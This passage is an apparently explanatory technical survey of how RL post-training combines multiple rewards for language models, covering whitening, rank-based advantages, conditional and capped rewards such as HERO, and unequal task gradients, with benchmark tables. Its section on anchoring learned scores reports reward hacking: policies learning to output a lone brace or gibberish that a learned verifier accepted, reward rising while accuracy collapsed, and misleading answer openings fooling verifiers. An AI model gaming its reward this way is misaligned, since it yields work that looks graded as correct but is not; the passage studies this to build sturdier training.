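To see why, take two rewards whose advantages have a variance of 1 and a correlation of c. The two rewards play the same role in Σ, so Σ^(−1/2) has one number, p, in both diagonal places and another, q, in both of the others:

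W₁ = pA₁ + qA₂

W₂ = qA₁ + pA₂

Adding the two lines gives

W₁ + W₂ = (p + q)(A₁ + A₂)

The variance of A₁ + A₂ is 2 + 2c. The whitened components are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the variance of W₁ + W₂ is 2. Therefore (p + q)²(2 + 2c) = 2, and

W₁ + W₂ = (A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + c)

Whitening and adding thus multiplies the plain sum by the same number for every response in the task. If both variances equal v instead of 1, the sum is also divided by √v. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* includes the same result in a proof about when whitening reverses a reward.

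In the four-response example, standardising the rewards and adding them put response 1 last, although it is correct, and response 4 slightly above average, although it is wrong. If the rewards had a correlation of −0.91 across the whole task, whitening would multiply all four advantages by 3.4. Both errors would remain, and the update would discourage response 1 and encourage response 4 more strongly.

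In a run with a single task, batch normalisation would cancel the factor. In a mixture, the factor changes the tasks' relative weights. It is 0.82 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.41 for a correlation of −0.5, so whitening raises the weight of a task whose rewards conflict by a factor of 1.73 relative to one whose rewards agree. GDPO alone gives less weight to tasks whose rewards conflict, and whitening removes that difference. Whitening therefore mostly sets task weights for three of LongCat-Flash's four tasks.

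The derivation assumes equal variances, which MAQ does not guarantee. Suppose a length reward is constant in three-quarters of the groups, so its advantage there is zero. Its standard deviation over the batch is then half that of a reward that varies in every group as strongly as the length reward does in the remaining quarter. If the two are uncorrelated, whitening doubles the length reward's relative weight in the groups where it varies.

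With three rewards, whitening can also correct double counting. Suppose the reward model and the checklist have a correlation of 0.6 on general writing tasks, while length is uncorrelated with both. Whitening keeps length at a weight of 1 and reduces the other two to 1/√1.6 ≈ 0.79 each, so the quality they both measure counts for less. The argument for RDPO fits this case best.

RDPO adds the whitened rewards with equal weights. Unequal weights can make whitening harmful. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* proves that with weights a > b > 0 and two rewards of equal variance, the reward with weight b ends up with a negative weight if the correlation exceeds

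2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. The paper tested these weights on school mathematics, with a format reward that a response could earn only if its answer was correct. The two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. As the formula predicts, the share of responses earning the format reward fell, from 67% at step 10 to 13% at step 500. Accuracy reached 81%, compared with 86% for GDPO.

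In tool-calling runs with three rewards, the same method achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average. Its accuracy on new prompts was 43.8%, against 44.6% for GDPO, but the difference was not statistically significant. With four rewards, it averaged 48.6%, against 51.6% for GDPO, over two runs each. These results show that a higher training reward does not always lead to higher accuracy on new prompts. They do not isolate the effect of whitening, because the method also computes each reward's mean and spread over the batch instead of the group.

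### Results on a small model and on LongCat-Flash

Bai and colleagues first tested RDPO on a smaller model from the same family. They also ran GDPO with only one of the two changes, either replacing its normalisation with MAQ or adding whitening. All figures are percentages. ArenaHard is a set of difficult open-ended prompts with a separate creative-writing part.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | MAQ only | Whitening only | RDPO |
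|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.64 | 76.52 | 78.56 | 81.70 | 81.33 | 83.55 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.58 | 60.21 | 58.54 | 59.69 | 60.31 | 60.42 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 12.90 | 13.30 | 14.00 | 12.30 | 13.80 | 14.40 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 30.10 | 26.10 | 24.00 | 27.50 | 25.20 | 21.50 |
| FullStackBench (code) | 55.57 | 55.87 | 55.87 | 56.19 | 56.70 | 56.91 |
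| HumanEval+ (code) | 82.93 | 82.93 | 83.54 | 85.37 | 84.15 | 85.37 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 77.84 | 77.78 | 77.25 | 77.78 | 77.25 | 78.51 |

The clearest gain is on IFEval, where RDPO scored five points above GDPO. The rule-based reward used in training measures much the same thing as IFEval, so the gain shows that the policy learned that reward better. Most of the other gains are small. On HumanEval+, RDPO and GDPO differ by three problems out of 164. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

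Every method lowered the creative writing score. RDPO, which combines MAQ and whitening, lowered it the most, from 30.1 to 21.5, while MAQ alone gave 27.5 and whitening alone 25.2. Bai and colleagues describe the two steps as complementary, which fits the IFEval results but not the creative writing results.

The whitening-only run's 2.8-point gain over GDPO on IFEval also needs explaining. Instruction following has two rewards, and GDPO gives them equal variances wherever both vary, so by the derivation above, whitening could not have done much to separate them. It may have given the task more weight relative to the others, or raised the weight of a reward that was often constant. Bai and colleagues found notable correlations mainly in mathematics, code and writing. If those correlations were positive, whitening would have reduced the weight of these tasks and so increased the relative weight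 of instruction following, but their curves show absolute correlations, so the signs are unknown. Chance variation between runs could also account for part of the gain.

On LongCat-Flash itself, they compared RDPO only with GRPO and the model before training:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 86.14 | 89.46 | 90.39 |
| GuideBench (following guidelines) | 87.81 | 84.35 | 87.04 |
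| SOP-Maze (following procedures) | 37.80 | 34.83 | 38.17 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.31 | 77.29 | 78.85 |
| GPQA (science) | 66.36 | 68.54 | 67.79 |
| WritingBench | 83.17 | 84.12 | 87.63 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 70.60 | 82.50 | 89.00 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 49.40 | 65.80 | 76.10 |
| FullStackBench | 65.06 | 67.16 | 66.48 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.68 | 89.02 | 91.46 |
| MBPP+ | 78.84 | 78.57 | 79.63 |
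| LiveCodeBench | 63.08 | 60.93 | 63.80 |

RDPO beat GRPO on ten of these twelve benchmarks, and by a wide margin on open-ended prompts. It was also slightly ahead on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which the table omits. On code, RDPO led on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, GRPO led on FullStackBench, and the model before training led on HumanEval+.

Without a GDPO run at this scale, the comparison can't show whether MAQ and whitening caused the improvement. Normalising each reward separately might have produced most of it. GRPO lowered the creative writing score on the small model and raised it on LongCat-Flash, so the direction probably depends on something other than the normalisation method, such as the model or the grader. In both cases RDPO moved the score further in the same direction, possibly because it made training follow the writing rewards more closely. That helps only if those rewards are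 reliable for the responses the model produces.

### Using ranks alone

MAQ keeps some information about the size of the gaps. Other methods use only the order of the scores. The sample-level part of TACE (Two-stage Advantage and Credit Estimation), which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, ranks the N responses in a group from worst to best and computes

A = Φ⁻¹((rank − ½) / N)

Subtracting a half keeps the positions away from 0 and 1. Tied responses each get the average of the values their ranks would have had without the tie, and all advantages in a zero-variance group are zero. Advantages have a magnitude of at most 1.53 in a group of eight and 2.89 in a group of 256, well below the largest values that standardisation allows.

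Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, space the advantages evenly from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst:

A = 2 − 4(rank − 1) / (G − 1)

Here rank 1 is the best response. The table compares the methods on the earlier scores and on the same scores with the highest replaced by an outlier. The MAQ values are calculated assuming β · IQR = 1 and the squeezing rule.

| Method | Scores −2, 1, 4, 5 | Scores −2, 1, 4, 50 |
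|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | −1.46, −0.37, +0.73, +1.10 | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, +1.72 |
| MAQ | −1.15, −0.19, +0.60, +1.15 | −1.15, −0.58, −0.15, +1.15 |
| TACE | −1.15, −0.32, +0.32, +1.15 | −1.15, −0.32, +0.32, +1.15 |
| GOPO | −2, −0.67, +0.67, +2 | −2, −0.67, +0.67, +2 |

With standardisation, the outlier turns the third response's advantage from positive to negative. The rank methods ignore the change, and MAQ lies in between.

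Chen and colleagues prove that with a continuous reward and an unlimited number of samples, TACE's advantages follow a standard normal distribution for every task, whatever the grader's scale or shape. Ties break this guarantee. In a group of eight without ties, the mean squared advantage is 0.85. With a binary reward, it is 0.59 if four responses are correct and 0.34 if one is. A reward model therefore has about two and a half times the mean squared advantage of an answer check on a hard prompt, while standardisation would give both a value of 1. (The appendix to their paper uses a slightly different rule for ties, which averages the ranks before applying Φ⁻¹. Under that rule, binary advantages do not generally sum to zero.)

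They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on questions with checkable answers. The full method also weights each token in a response by comparing the model's probability for that token with and without the correct answer provided, while keeping the average weight at 1. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes separate runs for each part of the method on three of the benchmarks.

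| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Ranks only | Token weights only | Full TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 62.44 | 65.11 | 65.31 | 64.17 | 68.67 |
| MathVista | 73.80 | 76.20 | 77.58 | 76.20 | 80.60 |
| MathVision | 47.37 | 48.82 | 52.76 | 50.53 | 56.58 |
| ZeroBench | 19.76 | 22.60 | – | – | 18.86 |
| WeMath | 54.10 | 56.57 | – | – | 45.62 |

Ranks alone did better than GRPO on three benchmarks, by 0.2, 1.4 and 3.9 points. This is the most direct evidence on rank normalisation, but Chen and colleagues took the GRPO results from another paper, whose training set-up they followed. The full method scored below the untrained model on ZeroBench and WeMath, by 8.5 points on WeMath. The separate runs do not cover those two benchmarks, so the cause could be the ranks, the token weights or the combination.

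Chance may explain some of the differences. Three short continuations of the same training run that differed only in data order varied by 4.2 points on a 262-question version of WeMath. The experiment also provides little evidence about mixing graders, since its rewards came from checking final answers. If those rewards marked answers as either right or wrong, there were no outliers whose influence ranking could reduce, and ranking only changed how much prompts with different pass rates counted.

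Choi and colleagues also tested GOPO on rewards from discriminative reward models, where ranking has a stronger rationale. These models learn from pairs of responses, so Choi and colleagues expect their scores to show which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. They trained three Qwen3 models with eight responses per prompt and used GPT-5 to compare outputs from GOPO and GRPO after the same number of steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52–61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat. It also reached GRPO's highest validation reward in about half as many steps.

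Some of that speed may come from larger updates. GOPO's mean squared advantage is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this produces larger gradients and moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Comparing the two at equal distances from the starting model, or giving GRPO a higher learning rate, would help to separate the benefit of ranking from the effect of step size.

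Ranks also make it easier to set the weight of a second reward. *RankBuffer* (2026) spaces its rank rewards evenly from −1 to +1, adds a weighted format reward, and then applies the GRPO formula. In a group of eight without ties, the rank rewards always have a standard deviation of 0.65, so a given format weight has the same size relative to that spread on every prompt. With raw reward-model scores, the relative size would change because the spread of the scores varies between prompts.

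### What ranks discard

Rank methods discard evidence of how certain a grader is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 between two reward-model scores means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response 50.2% of the time, while a gap of 3 means 95%. If the two responses are adjacent in rank in a group of four, GOPO sets their advantages 1.33 apart in both cases. The argument that reward models order responses better than they measure differences is therefore weakest when scores are close, because the order is then almost random.

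*GRRM* (2026), a paper on training translation models, points out that GRPO depends on the reward model ranking the responses in a group correctly, and that inverted ranks push the policy in the wrong direction. With standardisation, an inversion between two close scores does little harm if the group also contains large differences, because both responses get almost the same advantage. With ranks, it does as much harm as an inversion between two adjacent responses with very different scores.

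Ranking also hides serious failures. Four responses that meet 100%, 95%, 90% and 0% of a checklist get the same ranks as four that meet 100%, 95%, 90% and 85%, so the response that meets 0% is penalised no more than the one that meets 85%. Discarding the size of these gaps is harder to justify for graders whose intermediate scores have a clear meaning, such as the fraction of tests passed, than for a reward model with an arbitrary unit.

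GOPO's formula assigns a different rank to every response, so it needs a rule for ties. Without one, a mathematics group with two correct and two wrong answers would have one correct answer, chosen arbitrarily, receive +2 and the other +0.67.

MAQ preserves the relative distances between scores in a group but not the size of the differences. Because it divides each gap by the total of the group's gaps, it spreads scores of 0.700, 0.703, 0.706 and 0.707 over the same range of positions as scores of −2, 1, 4 and 5. MAQ and ranks therefore amplify noise much as standardisation does, and they too need a floor or a minimum gap based on the raw scores.

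## Making one reward conditional on another

Every method so far adds the rewards together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. After separate normalisation, a response that loses one standard deviation on correctness can regain it on length or style. Developers often want every correct response to rank above every wrong one, with the other rewards affecting only the order among correct responses and among wrong ones. A large enough weight on correctness produces this order in any one group, but the weight required varies. It is about 1.3 in the four-response example, and about 2.1 in a group of 16 where half the responses are correct and the only response that is too long is a correct one. A conditional reward instead makes this order part of the reward's definition.

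### Paying a reward only above a threshold

Liu and colleagues replace a reward r_k with

r̃_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, otherwise 0

where r_l is the reward that should come first and t is a threshold. In their mathematics experiment, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. The totals with weights of 1 are then:

| Response | Separate length reward | Conditional length reward |
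|---|---|---|
| Correct, short enough | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, short enough | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

With the condition, a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one instead of tying with it. Correct answers also still rank above wrong ones after GDPO normalises each reward separately, for any positive weights, because a correct answer scores higher on correctness and at least as high on length.

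In the group of 16, GDPO with equal weights gave the one overlong correct response an advantage of −2.87 before the batch step. When the length reward is conditional on correctness, only seven responses earn it, so its standard deviation rises from 0.24 to 0.50. The overlong response then gets +1 for correctness and −0.88 for length, and the update mildly reinforces it because the total is +0.12.

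Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with and without the condition, keeping both weights at 1. Each cell gives the result without the condition, then with it.

| Benchmark | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, too long | GDPO, accuracy | GDPO, too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% / 53.3% | 2.1% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 57.7% | 0.2% / 12.3% |
| AMC | 83.8% / 82.9% | 0.6% / 8.6% | 84.0% / 85.9% | 0.3% / 3.8% |
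| MATH | 94.1% / 93.2% | 0.5% / 2.7% | 93.9% / 93.9% | 0.1% / 1.4% |
| Minerva | 53.2% / 53.2% | 0.2% / 2.5% | 53.8% / 53.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 60.2% / 59.1% | 1.1% / 10.3% | 59.7% / 60.8% | 0.4% / 6.2% |

With GDPO and the conditional length reward, the model exceeded its original AIME accuracy of 55.4%, while its share of overlong responses was still far below the original 85.6%. Reducing the weight of the unconditional length reward had not raised accuracy as much. The condition also prevented most of the drop in correctness that occurred when the model first learned to write shorter responses.

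Allowing longer answers may explain some of the gain, but not all of it. GRPO's responses exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's, yet GRPO's accuracy rose only on AIME and fell on three other benchmarks.

The formula works as intended only if zero is the lowest possible value of the conditional reward. If the reward can be negative, a response that fails the condition can score higher than one that meets it. In the four-response example, the correct responses have reward-model scores of −2 and 1. Adding these scores to the correctness reward of 1, and adding nothing for wrong responses, gives totals of −1, 2, 0 and 0, so the first correct response ranks below both wrong ones. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 before applying the condition solves this. A length penalty that runs from −1 to 0 raises a similar problem, because a wrong answer would escape the penalty.

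A condition can also create a sharp jump in the total reward. In the coding experiment, only programs that passed every test earned the length reward, so a short program scores 0.9 if it passes nine of ten tests and 2 if it passes all ten. The last test therefore adds 1.1 points, while each of the others adds 0.1.

### Capping one reward by another

Instead of removing the secondary reward when the main one is low, a developer can limit it. For general writing, Bai and colleagues apply this rule to LongCat-Flash's reward-model score before any normalisation:

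r̃_rm = min(r_checklist, r_rm) if r_checklist < 0.5, otherwise r_rm

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. A few cases show how the cap works, with plain sums for simplicity:

| Checklist | Reward model | After the cap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In the first case, the cap stops polished writing from making up for missed requirements. If a response fails an essential item, its checklist reward is zero, and the cap reduces the reward-model score to zero as well. But a response below the threshold can still outscore one above it, as the response in the first row outscores the one in the last.

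The rule compares two rewards on largely unrelated scales. A checklist reward of 0.3 means the response met 30% of the weighted criteria, while the meaning of a rescaled reward-model score of 0.3 depends on the bounds used for rescaling. If those bounds place most scores below 0.3, the cap will rarely take effect. Normalising the rewards afterwards cannot correct this, because the comparison has already happened.

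Bai and colleagues similarly reduce the length reward when a task's main reward is below 0.5. For mathematics, where the main reward is 0 or 1, a cap sets the length reward for a wrong answer to zero, as Liu and colleagues' condition does.

LongCat-Flash does not compare runs with and without the caps, so its results cannot show how much the caps contributed. The caps may also work against RDPO's whitening step, because they tend to increase the correlation that whitening removes.

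### HERO's separate bands

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released in October 2025, keeps the reward model active for every response but confines its scores to narrow bands. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first divide each group into responses that a rule-based check accepts and responses that it rejects. They then rescale the reward-model scores s separately in each part:

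rejected: r̂ = −α + 2α · (s − min s) / (max s − min s + ε)

accepted: r̂ = (1 − β) + 2β · (s − min s) / (max s − min s + ε)

The minimum and maximum are taken over responses to the same prompt that received the same verdict, and ε prevents division by zero. Rejected responses receive rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. The two ranges do not overlap as long as α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for other training data.

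With bands of 0.05, the four-response example becomes:

| Response | Reward-model score | Advantage, raw sum | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −2 | −1.53 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | −0.22 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| 3 (wrong) | 4 | +0.65 | −0.05 | −1.09 |
| 4 (wrong) | 5 | +1.09 | 0.05 | −0.90 |

Both correct responses now rank above both wrong ones. The reward model still determines the order within each pair, but it changes each advantage by only about 0.1. The rescaling discards the size of the gaps, since the 3-point gap between the correct responses and the 1-point gap between the wrong ones both become the full width of a band. If a group has only one accepted response, it gets the lowest reward in its band, 0.95.

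The bands limit the reward model's influence only in groups where the check accepts some responses and rejects others. Suppose the check rejects all four responses. Their HERO rewards are −0.05, −0.007, 0.036 and 0.05. Dividing by the group spread cancels α and gives advantages of −1.46, −0.37, +0.73 and +1.10, the same as if the reward model were the only grader. With HERO, a group that would have zero variance under the check alone therefore trains on the reward model at full strength.

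HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If σ_u is the spread of the raw scores in a group and σ̄ is its running average over prompts, the weight is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ_u − σ̄)))

and the final reward is w · r̂. With the paper's default values of w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A spread 0.5 above average raises this to 1.89, and one 0.5 below reduces it to 0.61. (The appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6 as the values for the experiments.) The constant k has to suit the reward model's units. Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign of an informative prompt, although it may also reflect noise in the reward model.

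As written, this weighting has no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. To change the update, the trainer has to apply w after normalisation or leave out the division. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests applying w after normalisation, but its formula applies w to the reward.

### Experiments with HERO

Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base on the models' own correct answers, then trained them on mathematics problems. One training set had 2,000 problems for which a generated solution passed the rule-based check, another had 2,000 for which it did not, and a third had 1,000 of each. They compared HERO with the rule-based check alone and with the 7-billion-parameter reward model AceMath alone. Each table cell gives the average on four benchmarks with easily checked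 answers, then the average on two benchmarks that needed a language model as judge.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Rule-based check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
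| OctoThinker, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all 12 comparisons. For Qwen, the gains were largest after training on easily checked problems. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the conference version of the paper, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the check accepting few responses on the harder set, which leaves many groups with only rejections and weakens the signal. This explanation does not fit OctoThinker, whose gains over the better baseline were largest on the harder set.

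HERO lost much of its advantage on the judged benchmarks when compared with a more flexible verifier. After mixed training, Qwen3-4B scored 63.3 on those benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64.1 with HERO. The gap was wider after training on easily checked problems, at 62.5 to 66.3.

The ablations used Qwen trained on easily checked problems. The last column is for HardVerify-Math alone, one of the two judged benchmarks.

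| Version | Four checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO, bands of 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Band for rejected responses only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Band for accepted responses only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| No bands | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Bands of 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Bands of 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |
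| Best of three weighted raw sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |

The band for rejected responses helped more than the one for accepted responses. This is plausible because rejected responses include partly correct solutions and correct answers in an unexpected form. Wider bands reduced the scores here, but with mixed training data, bands of 0.1 did better than bands of 0.05 or 0.2. HardVerify-Math has only 250 questions, so differences of three or four points, including the one for prompt weighting, could be due to chance. The main results also use the band widths that scored best on these same benchmarks, so they may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

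The raw sums did little better than the rule-based check alone, which scored 58.3 and 61.0. HERO's lead over the raw sums shows that how the two graders are combined matters. But the comparison did not include sums of separately normalised rewards, which would also have corrected the difference in scale, so the benefit of putting correctness first remains uncertain.

### Why developers anchor learned scores to rules

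Training on the reward model alone can fail abruptly. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems using only AceMath's scores, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. With the same reward model on easily checked problems, accuracy rose steadily to about 80%. The reward-model results for the hard-to-check set probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

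Verifiers that judge correctness directly can fail too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used this verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B, applying it only to responses that a rule-based check had rejected.

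After about 450 training iterations, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the rule-based check alone. Training with the same verifier without fine-tuning reached 57.3% without this collapse, although that verifier was less accurate on a fixed set of answers. A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will withstand a policy that is learning to exploit it.

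To test this weakness, Huang and colleagues gave verifiers deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning their model had raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%. Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six main types of attack. When they used it to train a policy, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The risk of exploitation therefore depends on the verifier, and some learned verifiers may be safe enough to use without a strict rule.

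HERO limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the reward model. If a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, gibberish that the rule-based check rejects cannot rank above an accepted answer, whatever its reward-model score. But if the group has no accepted answers, the gibberish can still rank first and receive a large positive advantage.

### Costs of a strict condition

Errors in the rule-based check can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose response 4 in the example is correct, but the check does not recognise its form. HERO gives it an advantage of −0.90, even though the reward model scores it highest in the group. No reward-model score could raise its reward above response 1's, because rejected responses receive at most 0.05 and accepted ones at least 0.95.

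Such false rejections are common on some problems. Tao and colleagues tested graders on 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. The strictest rule-based check accepted only 10.1% of the correct responses, and the best accepted 68.4% without accepting any wrong ones. When scores of at least 1 counted as a pass, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct responses but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

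Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checks recognised an average of 86% of correct answers on common mathematics training sets, and one check recognised only 47% on a set of general science questions. The checks also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem may grow as a policy improves. One remedy is to have a language model review the rejections. This produced the 57.3% result above and added 25.7% to training time, but it gives the policy a learned verifier to exploit.

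Strict conditions also remove the secondary reward from prompts that the policy cannot yet solve. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct response. In those groups, a length reward that requires correctness is zero for every response, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The model then gets no reward for brevity on its hardest problems, which may help explain why overlong responses increased most on AIME.

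This loss of signal can be useful. A format reward that required correctness would not have reinforced seven of the eight wrong answers in the earlier group. But a model that rarely succeeds would also learn the format slowly, and an answer check often can't extract the answer unless the format is right. HERO avoids the loss by relying on the reward model in such groups, where no other reward constrains its scores.

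If the main reward is not binary, the developer also has to choose a threshold, and errors near it have large effects. For example, a response that meets two of six equally weighted checklist items and has a reward-model score of 0.9 gets a total of 0.67 under LongCat-Flash's rule. If the verifier wrongly accepts one more item, the checklist reward reaches 0.5, the cap no longer applies, and the total rises to 1.40. Without the cap, the same mistake would raise the total only from 1.23 to 1.40.

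A fixed threshold also loses its effect as the policy improves. Once nearly all responses meet at least half of their checklist, the cap rarely applies, and a high reward-model score can again make up for missed criteria. Raising the threshold restores the checklist's priority but removes more of the reward-model signal from difficult prompts.

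## Unequal gradients between tasks and how task weights are set

Normalisation and conditional rewards determine the size of each response's advantage. The trainer then multiplies that advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability, ∇ log π, and no grader controls the size of that gradient. Tasks that share an update can therefore change the parameters by very different amounts even when their advantages are equally large.

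### Large gradients without large gains

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference in gradients between tasks in two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) and a Llama model (3 billion). The experiments used GRPO, which gives every group with varying rewards the same mean squared advantage. Every task gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Each batch drew from all tasks with equal probability.

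One mixture combined programming problems, competition mathematics (MATH), questions about financial tables (FinQA) and Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number using arithmetic. The other contained three mathematics tasks: basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR problems.

Sampling noise makes a batch's gradient longer than the task's true gradient. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in the halves is independent, so it averages out, and the dot product estimates the squared length of the true gradient. They did this only for the last attention block to save computation, so their figures don't cover the rest of the network.

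In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient for code was up to 3.9 times as long as the one for MATH (15 times when squared), and the gradient for arithmetic was up to 5.7 times as long as those for the other mathematics tasks (33 times when squared). Because all tasks share one learning rate, arithmetic in effect had a learning rate up to 5.7 times that of the other mathematics tasks.

This would be useful if the tasks with large gradients were also improving fastest. To check, Wu and colleagues defined a task's learning gain as its average reward over the next few dozen steps minus its average over the previous few dozen. Code had one of the lowest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the lowest in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn on that task.

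They explain the mismatch with a result from optimisation theory. For an objective that meets two standard conditions, the squared gradient and the remaining room for improvement are related by

2μ ≤ (squared gradient) / (best possible value − current value) ≤ 2β

where β limits how sharply the objective curves and μ sets a minimum for how steep it is away from the best value. Within one task these constants are fixed, so the gradient shrinks as the task nears its best value. Different tasks have different constants. If μ and β both equal 0.5 for one task and 5 for another, the same remaining gap of 0.2 gives squared gradients of 0.2 and 2. Language-model training does not strictly meet the conditions, so this is an intuition about the result and not a proof of it.

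In a second test, they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, with a minimum share of 10% for each task. The table gives average test accuracy in percent, first with equal sampling and then with sampling by gradient size.

| Model | Four domains | Three mathematics tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 / 50.5 | 63.3 / 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 / 46.1 | 55.6 / 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 / 60.5 | 69.7 / 66.0 |

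Five of the six averages fell. Where the average fell most, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, but accuracy on DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. The Llama model averaged 43.7% on the four domains even in a variant with almost equal sampling shares, nearly three points below the run with exactly equal sampling. The experiment therefore shows, as Wu and colleagues claim, that gradient size is a poor guide to where training helps. It gives only weak evidence that following gradient size does harm, which they do not claim.

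### Why equal advantages can give unequal gradients

A task's gradient is the average of A · ∇ log π over its responses. An average of vectors cannot be longer than the average of their lengths, so

‖∇J‖ ≤ E[ |A| · ‖∇ log π‖ ]

Normalisation controls |A|, but the gradient also depends on the length of ∇ log π and on how closely the responses' contributions align in direction.

The gradient's length depends partly on how certain the model was of its tokens. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and picks one with probability p. The gradient of log p with respect to the model's scores for the two tokens is (1 − p, −(1 − p)). Its length is 0.71 at p = 0.5 and 0.014 at p = 0.99. Tokens that the model was almost sure to write contribute very little, so a task with mostly predictable responses tends to have small gradients.

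Two tasks with one group each can illustrate the effect of direction. Both groups have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and ∇ log π has length 2 for every response.

| Response | Advantage | ∇ log π, first task | ∇ log π, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1.73) |
| 2 | +1 | (2, 0) | (1, −1.73) |
| 3 | −1 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| 4 | −1 | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1.73) |

After multiplication by the advantages, the first task's contributions are all (2, 0), so their average is also (2, 0). In the second task, the first components are all 1 and the second components cancel, so the average is (1, 0). The second task's gradient is half as long, and its squared length is a quarter as large. A task may behave like the first if its correct responses have much in common, and like the second if they succeed in different ways. That would fit the large gradients for arithmetic, but Wu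 and colleagues did not measure the two factors separately.

They did test three simpler explanations:

- **Advantages.** Within a task, larger absolute advantages usually went with larger gradients. Across tasks the relationship disappeared. At the same average absolute advantage, MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA.
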